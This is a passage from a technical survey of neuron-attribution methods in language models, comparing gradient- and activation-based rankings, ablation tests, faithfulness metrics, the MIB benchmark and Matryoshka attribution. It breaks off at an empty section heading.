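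This is close to the 92.2% that Tigges and colleagues removed, but removing activations that are already zero doesn't affect any prediction, whereas removing weak ones changes the model's output and may harm some predictions much more than others. Individual tokens may also use different numbers of neurons even though the batch averages are steady.

Another option is to add a penalty to the training loss. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* used a ReLU in the gate and a penalty proportional to the average absolute activation. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons in each MLP block, an average of 911 neurons per block were active on each token without the penalty. With a mild penalty, the average fell below 30, or about 0.5% of the block's neurons, and average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%.

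The number of active neurons again varied widely between tokens. Within a layer, the token with the most active neurons often had more than ten times the average. Words that carry a lot of information, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated many neurons, as did the first few tokens of a text, where the model has little context. Even with a penalty so strong that the average was less than one active neuron per block, a small fraction of tokens activated several hundred.

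Under the mild penalty, the average number of active neurons per block fell from 39 in a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 24 in a 2-billion-parameter one, with almost no loss of accuracy at either size. In the 23 ordinary models, by contrast, the number kept per token rose with size, although that number covers all the layers together. A large model therefore doesn't have to use more neurons in each block, and training that penalizes activity can evidently produce one that uses very few.

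In these models, setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing, so any neuron that contributes directly to the output must be active. But the order of the active neurons is harder to interpret. A model can reduce the penalty by halving a neuron's activation and doubling its output weights, which leaves the neuron's contribution to the residual stream unchanged. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, discourages this but doesn't rule it out, so there is good reason to multiply each activation by the length of the neuron's output weight vector before ranking the active neurons.

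## Testing the selected units by intervention

We can test any ranking of units by intervening on them. If the top 200 units account for a model's preference for "are" over "is", the preference should remain when we ablate all the others. This test takes one forward pass per prompt, however many units we ablate, so it is practical even in models where ablating each unit separately isn't.

To test a ranking, we keep the top k units at the values they compute, replace the activations of the rest, and record the output. Plotting the output against k shows how many units we have to keep to reproduce the full model's behaviour. The keep-the-strongest test works the same way, but keeps different neurons at each token and measures average loss on ordinary text. Researchers who test gradient-based rankings usually keep one set of units for a whole task and measure the model's preference between two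 particular answers.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Let m be the output quantity, such as the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over the test prompts. For a set of units K, we need four values of m: with all units intact, with none intact, with only K intact, and with everything except K intact. Arora and colleagues combine these into two measures:

faithfulness = (m(only K) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

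completeness = (m(all but K) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the full model's preference by itself, and a completeness of 0, because none of the preference remains without it. Researchers often call such a set a circuit. The name "completeness" is confusing because lower values are better. It is also unrelated to the attribution property of the same name, which means that the scores add up to the full change in output.

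If the units' effects add up, faithfulness and completeness always sum to 1, so completeness adds no information. It becomes useful when units interact. If two units can replace each other, a set containing only one of them can have a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is then also 1 because the other unit still produces the output when we remove the first. If the output is instead the smaller of two activations, both units are necessary, so either one alone has a faithfulness of 0 and a completeness of 0.

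Both measures are ratios of averages, so errors on different prompts can cancel. Suppose the full model's preference is equally strong on two prompts. A set of units that produces 150% of that preference on one prompt and 50% on the other has a faithfulness of 1, although it doesn't match the full model on either prompt.

### How the replacement value changes the verdict

The invented network with the output 0.05A − 3B + 1.5C shows how much these measures depend on the type of ablation. The activations A, B and C are 8, 0 and 2 on "The parents" and 8, 1 and 0 on "The parent". Counterfactual ablation is resample ablation with a matched prompt, here "The parent". The table lists faithfulness and then completeness for each set.

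| Ablation | m(none) | m(all) | Only C kept | B and C kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 3.4 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| Counterfactual | −2.6 | 3.4 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.00 |

With zero ablation, C alone looks almost sufficient and B looks useless. The missing 12% comes from A, which has the same value for singular and plural subjects. With the other two ablations, C accounts for only half of the preference, and B and C together account for all of it. Zero ablation measures which units build up the logit difference from nothing, while counterfactual ablation measures which units make the output differ between these two prompts. Counterfactual ablation is clearly the better choice for studying grammatical number.

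Mean and counterfactual ablation give the same ratios here only because the network is linear, and they can differ in a real model. The average of a singular and a plural activation may be a value that never occurs, which could cause the damage Li and Janson call spoofing. Counterfactual values come from a real prompt, but combining them with values kept from another prompt can also produce an unnatural state.

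The number of units we need to keep also depends on which text we use to compute the mean. If we average over sentences from the same task, the ablated units still carry everything those sentences have in common, such as that a verb should come next. The kept units then only have to supply what distinguishes one sentence from another. Averaging over general text would remove some of that shared information, so we would probably have to keep more units.

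### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues used these measures to compare different kinds of units in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used four subject-verb agreement tasks, in which the prompt ends just before the verb:

- a plain subject ("The parents")
- a subject followed by a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars")
- a subject followed by a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like")
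- a verb inside the relative clause ("The athlete that the managers")

In each task, they computed scores on 300 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the verb's subject is singular or plural. They averaged the scores over the pairs and kept the k highest-scoring units. They tested this selection on 40 other pairs by setting all the remaining units to their mean activations.

With integrated gradients scores, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates with similar faithfulness and completeness. Each layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the smaller circuits. The gap was about the same in the smaller model Gemma 2 2B.

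The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, but switching to RelP closed this gap. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP gave better results than integrated gradients in almost every setting and needed one backward pass instead of ten. The main exception was autoencoder features in the residual stream, where RelP brought no improvement.

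A five-token prompt has about 2.3 million neuron activations in this model, so 200 is less than 0.01% of them. This is strong evidence that a gradient-based ranking can find a very small set of neurons that controls a particular choice. It doesn't mean that 200 neurons are enough to run the model, because the attention heads still work and aren't counted, and the ablated neurons are set to their average values for the task. The measure also covers only the preference between two forms of the same verb.

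The keep-the-strongest test has only one of these advantages, working attention heads. On that test, the 8-billion-parameter Granite model in the 23-model study by inneratom-ai needed about 170,000 neurons per token, 850 times as many as a model of similar size needed for a single grammatical choice. The two numbers don't conflict, because the larger one covers everything the model predicts in ordinary text, with the remaining neurons set to zero.

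Most text doesn't come in matched pairs, so Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with scores computed from the original prompts alone, using zero as the baseline. Neuron circuits remained much smaller than circuits in the other original coordinates, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. Both results also held when they tested the circuits with zero ablation instead of mean ablation. The replacement value therefore doesn't seem to change how the methods compare, though it may change how faithful a particular set is.

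A small set of neurons can still have a complicated structure. Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons and scored the connections between them, up to half a million per prompt. Using RelP scores for direct effects, they had to keep about 100,000 connections, far too many to check by hand, to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

### Comparing methods on a benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) lets researchers test scoring methods on the same models and tasks. Its circuit track covers 12 combinations of task and model. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks are choosing the correct one of two names, addition, subtraction, and multiple-choice questions, including some on school science. In the original benchmark, methods score whole attention heads and MLP blocks, or the connections between them, and the tests use counterfactual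 ablation.

MIB summarises the faithfulness curve in two ways, where F(p) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a proportion p of the units:

CPR = area under F(p)

CMD = area under |1 − F(p)|

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, as is a lower circuit-model distance (CMD). A ranking that matched the full model at every circuit size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

Arora and colleagues report CMD scores for connections in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five tasks. RelP and ordinary attribution patching both scored 0.08, and a random ordering scored 0.74. They describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark, and it had or shared the best score on three of the five tasks. But given the equal averages, RelP's clear advantage for individual neurons doesn't seem to extend to connections between large components.

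The same results show why the scores should estimate the effect of the intervention used in the test. When attribution patching estimated the effect of mean ablation instead of counterfactual ablation, its average CMD nearly doubled, to 0.15.

The choice between IG-inputs and conductance matters little on the benchmark. Arora and colleagues report in *Matryoshka Attribution* that the two strongly agree in practice, probably because activations in these models change at a fairly steady rate along the path. Earlier benchmarks may therefore have lost little by neglecting conductance.

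### Learning a ranking from the intervention

Gradient methods score the units first and leave the intervention for later. Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, instead learns the scores by running the intervention thousands of times and adjusting them to improve the result. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a pair of prompts and a random budget k, the number of units to keep.
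2. Turn the current scores into mask weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the model, giving each unit a mixture of the value it computes and its value on the counterfactual prompt.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, and adjust the scores to favour the original answer.

The mask weight for a unit with score s is σ(s + c), where σ is the sigmoid function and c is chosen so that the weights add up to the budget, k. For three units with scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. The first unit then takes 71% of its value from its own computation and 29% from the other prompt. A budget of 2 raises the weights to about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every unit's weight rises with the budget, so one set of scores gives a circuit of every size, each nested in the next. The final test uses an ordinary mask that keeps the top k units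 completely and replaces the rest.

The method is closely related to gradient scores. If all units start with equal scores and training uses plain gradient descent, the first step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients that puts more weight on the middle of the path, with the average over all units subtracted. Later steps measure gradients while the lower-ranked units are mostly replaced, which gives information about interactions that a gradient on the intact model can't provide. For example, if two units can each saturate the output alone, both have zero gradients when both are fully on, but non-zero gradients when the mask reduces them both enough.

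Matryoshka attribution ranked first on the MIB leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 for connections against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead ranged from 45.9% to 343.0% across combinations of task and model. In the paper's own node-level tests, which rank whole heads and MLP blocks, it significantly outperformed every other method. One of these ranked components by the exact effect of replacing each one alone, so that effect is evidently not the best guide to which components work well together.

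But a CPR of 5.6 is far above 1, the score of a circuit that reproduces the model at every size. On average, the partial circuits' logit difference in favor of the right answer was 5.6 times the full model's. This can happen when some units reduce that difference. If four units contribute 5, 5, −4 and −4, the full model's logit difference is 2, while keeping only the first two gives 10, for a faithfulness of 5. The method finds such sets because its training objective here was to maximize the logit difference.

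These circuits must score badly on CMD. If faithfulness averages 5.6, its average distance from 1 is at least 4.6, much worse than the 0.74 of a random ordering on the Llama tasks. The leaderboard result therefore shows that the method is very good at finding components that promote an answer. It is much weaker evidence that these components reproduce how the full model combines evidence for and against that answer. The method could instead use a loss that penalises any departure from the full model's output, which would be better suited to finding components that reproduce this behaviour.

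Arora and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness can go far above 1, and they describe a second weakness of CPR, which is that it averages over circuit sizes on a linear scale. This gives half of the weight to circuits with more than half of the units. A random ordering gets about 0.25 from that range alone, because faithfulness has to reach 1 once every unit is included. The smallest circuit in the average has 0.1% of the units. For neurons on a five-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 2,300 neurons, more than ten times the 200 in the circuit for subject-verb agreement.

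They therefore propose a measure called compactness. It takes the share of test prompts on which the original answer still has a higher logit than the counterfactual answer, and averages that share over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% of the units therefore counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%, and overshooting doesn't raise the score.

They extended the benchmark to individual neurons and autoencoder features, and added agreement and arithmetic tasks. Matryoshka attribution had the highest CPR for every kind of unit. On compactness, it beat integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and was slightly worse for others. Training it more often on small budgets could make it beat integrated gradients, but would lower its CPR somewhat. A learned ranking is therefore only modestly better than a good gradient method at finding small sets.

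Learning a ranking also requires choosing suitable settings. With the optimiser Adam's default settings, the method did worse on neurons than with plain gradient descent, and on some tasks it did worse than integrated gradients in compactness. Adam divides each update by the typical size of that unit's gradient, so at first it uses little more than the gradient's sign. Increasing the constant in Adam's denominator from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² preserved more of the differences in gradient size and solved the problem.

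A more basic limitation is that the method learns one score per unit for a whole dataset, which took 5,000 training steps per task in the neuron experiments. The scores can identify neurons useful across many arithmetic prompts, but they can't show which neurons a single prediction relies on. Arora and colleagues suggest training another network to predict scores for individual examples, which would remove this limitation if it worked.

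### An impossibility theorem for attribution scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to test rankings instead of trusting the properties of the method that produced them. It studies attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of one variable each, every variable gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used attribution method, have both properties.

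The theorem is about someone who sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the output changes when one variable moves slightly, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Success is measured by the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true and the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. With random guessing, these chances always add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the scores come from a complete and linear method, no way of reading them is guaranteed to do better than guessing across all the models in a reasonably rich class.

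Two functions of one variable show why. In both, x has a baseline of 0 and a current value of 2. The first function is x/2, and the second rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 1 as x goes from 1 to 2. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both cases. Yet increasing x slightly raises the first output and lowers the second. The plain gradient distinguishes the two functions because it is 0.5 for the first and −1 for the second.

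Complete scores depend on the function's behaviour all the way to the baseline, while the question concerns only its behaviour near the input. The proof requires the model class to include enough piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do. It covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets, so the problem isn't limited to invented functions.

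The theorem is a weaker objection to using these scores to choose units for ablation. It requires the baseline to lie outside the range of small changes being studied, but ablation moves a unit to a replacement value, which we can choose as the baseline. In the example, setting x to 0 lowers both outputs by exactly 1, which matches the scores. If the units' effects are additive, a complete and linear method gives each unit a score equal to the effect of ablating it to its baseline. The scores can still fail when units interact, but this can be shown without the theorem. The theorem applies more directly to steering, where someone might infer from a positive score that a slightly higher activation would make an answer more likely.

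Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the scores are for and then evaluating the model repeatedly for that purpose. Arora and colleagues reply that Matryoshka attribution does this because it directly optimises the result of the intervention. They also point out that the theorem doesn't apply, since their method is neither complete nor linear. Adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking and the masks unchanged, so the sum of the scores is arbitrary. If there is only one unit, its mask weight must equal the budget whatever its score is, so the score stays at zero.

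The point about optimising the intervention is the stronger of the two. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make a method good, since a method can be neither complete nor linear and still be useless. But optimising the intended result only helps if the objective measures what we want to know, and the CPR of 5.6 shows that an objective can reward something other than reproducing the model.

### Preserving an answer and breaking it

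The number of units that are enough to produce an answer can be very different from the number we have to remove to destroy it. Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a model usually still recalls a fact correctly unless many neurons change. Most of those neurons represent ideas related to the fact, and the model recalls facts through several paths that run through such ideas. They conclude that facts are spread over many neurons but still readable.

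This is compatible with small sufficient sets, even if no unit backs up another. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of its strongest rival, and the rest of the model contributes −2.5. The margin is then 7.5. Any three of the neurons are enough for a right answer, with a margin of 0.5, but we have to switch off eight of them to make the model wrong. The effective number of units, calculated from the ten equal scores, is 10. These three numbers differ because they measure different properties of the same network.

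Accuracy and faithfulness can also give very different scores, as in this example. Keeping three of the ten neurons preserves the right answer, so a measure based on accuracy gives them a perfect score. But with zero ablation their faithfulness is only 0.3, because they restore 3 of the 10 units of logit difference that the neurons supply. Compactness uses accuracy, so it will tend to favour smaller sets than faithfulness does whenever the model's logit difference is well above what the right answer requires.

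Single neurons can sometimes change an answer. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scaled the activation of one neuron in layer 23, which they associate with saying a capital, to between zero and twice its normal value. On most of the questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This is consistent with Shone and Dunlap, who describe what usually happens. The answer "Texas" suggests that the model still connects Dallas with Texas, and that the neuron mainly affects which kind of answer it gives.

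RelP selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states.

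These experiments are good evidence that the neurons influence the answer in the expected way, but weaker evidence that the model relies on them, because a multiplier of −4 can push a neuron to values it would never reach by itself. Ablating the neurons, or replacing their values with those from a question about another state, would test reliance more directly.

### Whether concentrated gradients predict small sets

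The interventions in this section can be used to test whether a concentrated gradient, as Saphra and Lopez measured it, predicts a small sufficient set. No one appears to have run this test, which would require measuring both the gradient's concentration and the size of the smallest faithful set for many different predictions.

The closest evidence comes from agreement tasks, where Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons had both the wider spread of scores and the smaller circuits. They explain that when a few scores are very large, fewer units are needed to reach the same total. But they compared a few unit types rather than different predictions, and they didn't calculate a norm ratio. Their scores were also integrated gradients averaged over 300 pairs, so the result is weak evidence about the raw gradient of one prediction. The study by inneratom-ai measured set sizes in many models,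 but it ranked neurons by activation and didn't compute gradients.

There are good reasons to expect some relationship. If the units' effects add up and the scores are exact, the faithfulness of the top k units equals their share of the total score, so concentrated scores guarantee a small set. Three things can weaken this link:

- The norm ratio depends mostly on the largest scores, while a faithful set may also need a long tail of small ones.
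- Scores of opposite sign can make a few units overshoot the full output, so faithfulness may reach 1 long before the set includes everything that matters.
- When units interact, their individual scores don't determine what they do together.

The link is even weaker for raw gradients, because counterfactual ablation of a unit has no effect if its activation is the same on both prompts, however large its gradient. The concentration that Saphra and Lopez measured would predict small sets only if units with large gradients also tended to have activations that change between the two prompts.

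A useful experiment would compute the effective number of units for each of several thousand matched prompt pairs, once from the raw gradient and once from the gradient multiplied by the difference in activation. The next step would be to find the smallest set of neurons that keeps faithfulness within a chosen range, such as 0.9 to 1.1, for each pair, and to correlate the size of that set with each effective number within each task. Testing 20 set sizes takes only 20 forward passes per ranking, so this is feasible even for large models.

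The same scores shouldn't determine both the concentration and the order in which units enter the set. Noise in the scores makes them look less concentrated and also worsens the ranking, so the set has to include more units. Concentration and set size could then be correlated even if the model relied on the same number of units for every prediction. It would help to use the gradients only to shortlist neurons, then order those neurons by their measured ablation effects. This would add a few hundred forward passes per pair, and interactions could still make the sets larger than necessary.

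## Gradient-based and activation-based rankings compared

Few researchers have ranked the same model's units by both gradients and activations and then intervened on the units to test which ranking was better. In the largest comparison, gradient times activation was much better at finding small groups of neurons that work together. But when another team switched off half of the neurons in four models, ranking by activation did better than every standard gradient score. This is probably because a gradient predicts the effect of a small change, and switching off half of the neurons is a large change.

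### A search for reusable groups of neurons

Shilov and colleagues looked for small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work together on many different prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. Score every MLP neuron at the final token position of ten million prompts, and list the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers, 150 per prompt.
2. Count how often each pair of neurons appears in the same list, and link the pairs that do so far more often than chance predicts.
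3. Divide the linked neurons into groups with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding densely linked clusters, at six settings from coarse to fine.
4. Test the groups of up to 128 neurons by ablation on about ten million new prompts.

Step 2 compares the count with chance because two neurons that are each on many lists will often appear together anyway. If each is on the list for 1% of ten million prompts, they would appear together about 1,000 times by chance. Shilov and colleagues require a count at least eight standard deviations above the number expected by chance, which here means about 1,250.

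A group has to pass three tests on a prompt. Each test sets some neurons to zero in chosen layers of the group and measures the KL divergence between the original and new next-token distributions.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All neurons outside the group | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All neurons | At least 0.7 |

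In the last two tests, the few neurons that rank highly on a large share of all prompts stay on. When the model is almost certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability falls to about 50%, and 0.2 means it falls to about 82%. Without the layer test, any group would look sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't need.

Shilov and colleagues call a prompt explained if some group passes all three tests for at least one layer. In the main run, 10.3% of the new prompts were explained. The share falls to 8.7% if a single group has to pass for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for twelve layers.

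### Coverage by score

Shilov and colleagues compared scores by repeating the search on one million prompts, changing only the score used to select the top five neurons in each layer. They tested the resulting groups on 852,263 prompts. The gradient scores all use absolute values, and the output is the log probability of the top token unless the table lists a different one.

| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
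| --- | --- |
| Gradient times activation | 9.94% |
| Gradient times standardised activation | 9.04% |
| Gradient times activation, for the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Gradient times activation, for the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Activation times length of output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |

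Leaving out the gradient reduces coverage about twice as much as leaving out the activation. The choice of output quantity has a much smaller effect, about one percentage point. This is good evidence that activations alone are a poor way to find the neurons behind particular predictions, even after correcting for scale or for each neuron's usual level.

Shuffled groups explained slightly more prompts than groups chosen by activation scores, but this doesn't show that activation scores are no better than chance. Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled groups by taking the successful groups from gradient times activation and swapping neurons between them within each layer. The shuffled groups therefore contain neurons that a gradient score had already selected, but in the wrong combinations. Groups of neurons drawn at random from the whole layer would be a much weaker baseline.

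The shuffled result also indicates how often groups pass by chance. With thousands of groups and many sets of layers to try, some groups will pass on some prompts without being meaningful units. The first ten shuffled groups explain less than 0.2% of prompts, and reaching 2.91% takes thousands more.

The tests favour gradient times activation because it estimates the effect of zero ablation. A neuron already near zero can't pass the necessity test, however large its gradient, which probably explains much of the lower coverage for gradients alone. Mean ablation would suit the standardised version better, so the gap between 9.94% and 9.04% could shrink or reverse under a different ablation.

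Zero ablation should also favour activation scores, because setting a neuron to zero changes its value most when the neuron is strongly active. Activation scores did badly despite this, which makes the result more convincing.

### What coverage leaves out

Coverage is only an indirect measure of whether a score ranks neurons correctly. A score could rank the right neurons highest on every prompt and still have low coverage if those neurons rarely recur in the same combinations. The score also affects which prompts count, because Shilov and colleagues test a group only on prompts where at least one of its neurons is among the top five in its layer. A more direct test would ablate the top neurons from each ranking on each prompt separately and compare the changes in the prediction.

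All the figures come from one model, and the method scores and ablates neurons only at the final token position. The Leiden algorithm puts each neuron in only one group at each setting, although a neuron may take part in several computations.

The main run leaves about 90% of prompts unexplained, and even for an explained prompt it may account for only one layer's contribution. Shilov and colleagues point out that a missing group doesn't prove that the model lacks a small mechanism. The prompts may have contained too few examples of the behaviour, or the algorithm may have separated neurons that work together.

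The method finds frequent behaviours most easily. When a language model sorted the groups from one setting by function, 42.3% dealt with common phrases such as "each other". Only 2.9% dealt with grammar, but these accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted groups explained.

### Recovering known arithmetic neurons

Shilov and colleagues also checked gradient times activation against neurons that other researchers had already found. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that perform base-10 addition. The model uses them for sums and for questions about hours, months and weekdays. To find them, Feucht and colleagues first learned which directions in the layer's output carry the calculation, then selected neurons whose output vectors point along those directions.

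For each type of question, Shilov and colleagues averaged the gradient-times-activation scores over 256 prompts and took the top 40 neurons in the layer.

| Type of question | Known neurons among the top 40 |
| --- | --- |
| Addition | 17 of 28 |
| Hours | 20 of 26 |
| Months | 13 of 16 |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 |

A random choice of 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons would include fewer than 0.1 of the 28 on average, so the agreement is far above chance. The known neurons were not selected by their gradients, so the agreement is also between two quite different methods. However, this check did not include an activation ranking. Neurons that perform addition may also be strongly active on sums, so we can't tell how many of them that simpler ranking would have found.

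### Six neurons that can stand in for one another

The six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an" show why testing neurons one at a time can be misleading. They are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, which have 86,016 MLP neurons in total. When Shilov and colleagues kept only these six neurons and four always-on ones in those layers, the median KL divergence from the original prediction was just 0.053 on 8,000 prompts ending in "an".

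They then tried keeping each of the 64 possible subsets of the six neurons, using 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests. They kept the other neurons in those layers off, except for the four that are always on.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.56 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
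| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The layer-14 neuron restores most of the prediction by itself, but removing it from the full group has almost no effect. Ranking the six by the damage from removing each one would make them all appear to do nothing, while ranking them by how much each restores alone would make the layer-14 neuron look essential. Neither ranking describes the group well, because its members can largely replace one another.

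Gradient times activation should give low scores to neurons with such good substitutes. The search could still find these six because it takes the top five neurons in each layer, however small their scores. A single score cutoff for the whole model might have missed some of them.

Ablating the six neurons does more damage than ablating nearly every neuron in their layers, with a median KL divergence of 4.99 versus 3.15. This is plausibly because the other neurons promote words with the right meaning, whatever letter they start with. On "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial". If the other neurons are ablated too, nothing in those layers promotes "crucial" so strongly.

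Some groups have less redundancy. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Single ablations are therefore informative for some groups but not others, and only testing neurons together can show which.

### Knowledge neurons

An influential early comparison also favoured gradients, but its activation baseline was weak. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that express facts when BERT fills in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They used integrated gradients to score BERT-base's 36,864 MLP neurons at the position of the blank, taking the probability of the correct answer as the output and using 20 steps from zero to the actual activation.

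For each fact, they wrote the question in about nine ways. They kept neurons that scored more than a fifth of the maximum on most of these versions, adjusting what counted as "most" so that each fact had two to five neurons on average. The baseline used the same procedure with the raw activation as the score.

| Measure | Integrated gradients | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
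| Neurons shared by two facts of the same type | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different types | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability with the neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change with their activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation on text about the fact | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on random text | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The activation baseline mostly selected neurons that are active on any text. Nearly half of the neurons it chose for one fact also appeared for an unrelated fact, and they were almost as active on random text as on text about the fact. Requiring a neuron to score highly on several versions of a question makes this worse, because a neuron that is always active meets that requirement easily. A standardised activation would have been a fairer baseline. Shilov and colleagues' results suggest that it would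 still do worse than a gradient score, though they used a very different model and test.

The 29% reduction also leaves most of the answer's probability intact, so on average the model doesn't depend on these four neurons alone. Dai and colleagues note that the neurons for some relations may be more widely distributed, in which case better control would require a larger set.

They also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' output vectors, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But random neurons are mostly weakly active, so editing their output vectors has little effect. Editing any strongly active neuron this way could promote the new answer, whether or not the neuron had anything to do with the old one. The neurons from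 the activation baseline would have been a better control.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) criticises the broader claim that MLP neurons store knowledge in addition to simple patterns. The experiments by Dai and colleagues can't settle this, since a neuron that only promotes "Dublin" after certain phrases would pass the same tests. This criticism is about what the neurons mean, so it doesn't undermine the finding that integrated gradients selected more influential neurons than activation did.

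Some knowledge neurons also have substitutes. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes a search that first suppresses each selected neuron alone. It then suppresses the ones that made little difference in pairs, and records the pairs whose joint removal clearly lowers the answer's probability. Testing pairs is practical for a handful of neurons, but BERT-base has about 680 million possible pairs, so a score that takes less compute has to produce the shortlist first.

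### When damage is too general

A large drop in a prediction's probability doesn't prove that a ranking found the neurons specific to that prediction. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) removed ten neurons from GPT-2 large and measured the probability of the last word in ten hateful sentences. It didn't test a gradient score, but it compared ranking neurons by activation with ranking them by the effect of ablating each one separately. The average probability was 0.007 after removing the ten most active neurons and 0.100 after removing the ten ranked highest by single ablation, although the second set lowered the average log probability more.

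Their own method ranks neurons by how much each one affects a list of words related to hate. Removing the ten neurons it ranked highest lowered the average log probability to −12.2. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would score −10.8, so the damaged model did worse than uniform guessing. This suggests the removal disrupted the model's predictions in general. Repeating the test on ordinary text would show whether the neurons are specifically connected with hateful language.

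### Switching off half of the neurons

Ranking by activation does better when the aim is to save computation. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, scored MLP neurons and attention heads for each generated token. In each layer, they kept a fixed share of units with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. They then evaluated the models' answers to questions with BLEU, which compares an answer's wording with that of reference answers. The table gives the BLEU scores with half of the units kept.

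| Score | Phi-2 | Gemma-2B | MobiLlama-0.5B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation magnitude | 25.3 | 6.95 | 2.86 | 13.58 |
| Raw gradient | 5.3 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| Gradient times activation | 22.5 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 4.2 |
| Absolute gradient times activation | 23.7 | 3.06 | 2.55 | 10.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 23.4 | 1.56 | 1.48 | – |
| Corrected gradient times activation | 29.6 | 8.04 | 4.63 | 24.48 |
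| Full model | 33.9 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 26.52 |

Activation magnitude outperformed every uncorrected gradient score on all four models. This seems to contradict Shilov and colleagues, but they selected five neurons per layer, while Song and colleagues kept thousands. Removing half of the units greatly changes the inputs to later layers, so the original gradients may no longer apply. Removing the units with the weakest activations tends to change those inputs less, whichever output we are studying.

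The results at other settings fit this explanation. When Song and colleagues removed only 10% of the units, gradient times activation beat activation magnitude on three of the four models. On Llama-3-8B, for example, gradient times activation scored 20.73 and activation magnitude scored 14.95.

The sign of the score also matters, because plain gradient times activation removes units that make the next token less likely before it removes units that do nothing. Losing the units that make it less likely can make the model overconfident or lead it to favour different tokens. Taking the absolute value keeps strong units of both signs, and this more than doubled the BLEU score on Llama-3-8B. The gradient for the current token also leaves out any information a unit writes that only later tokens use.

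### The correction for dependence between neurons

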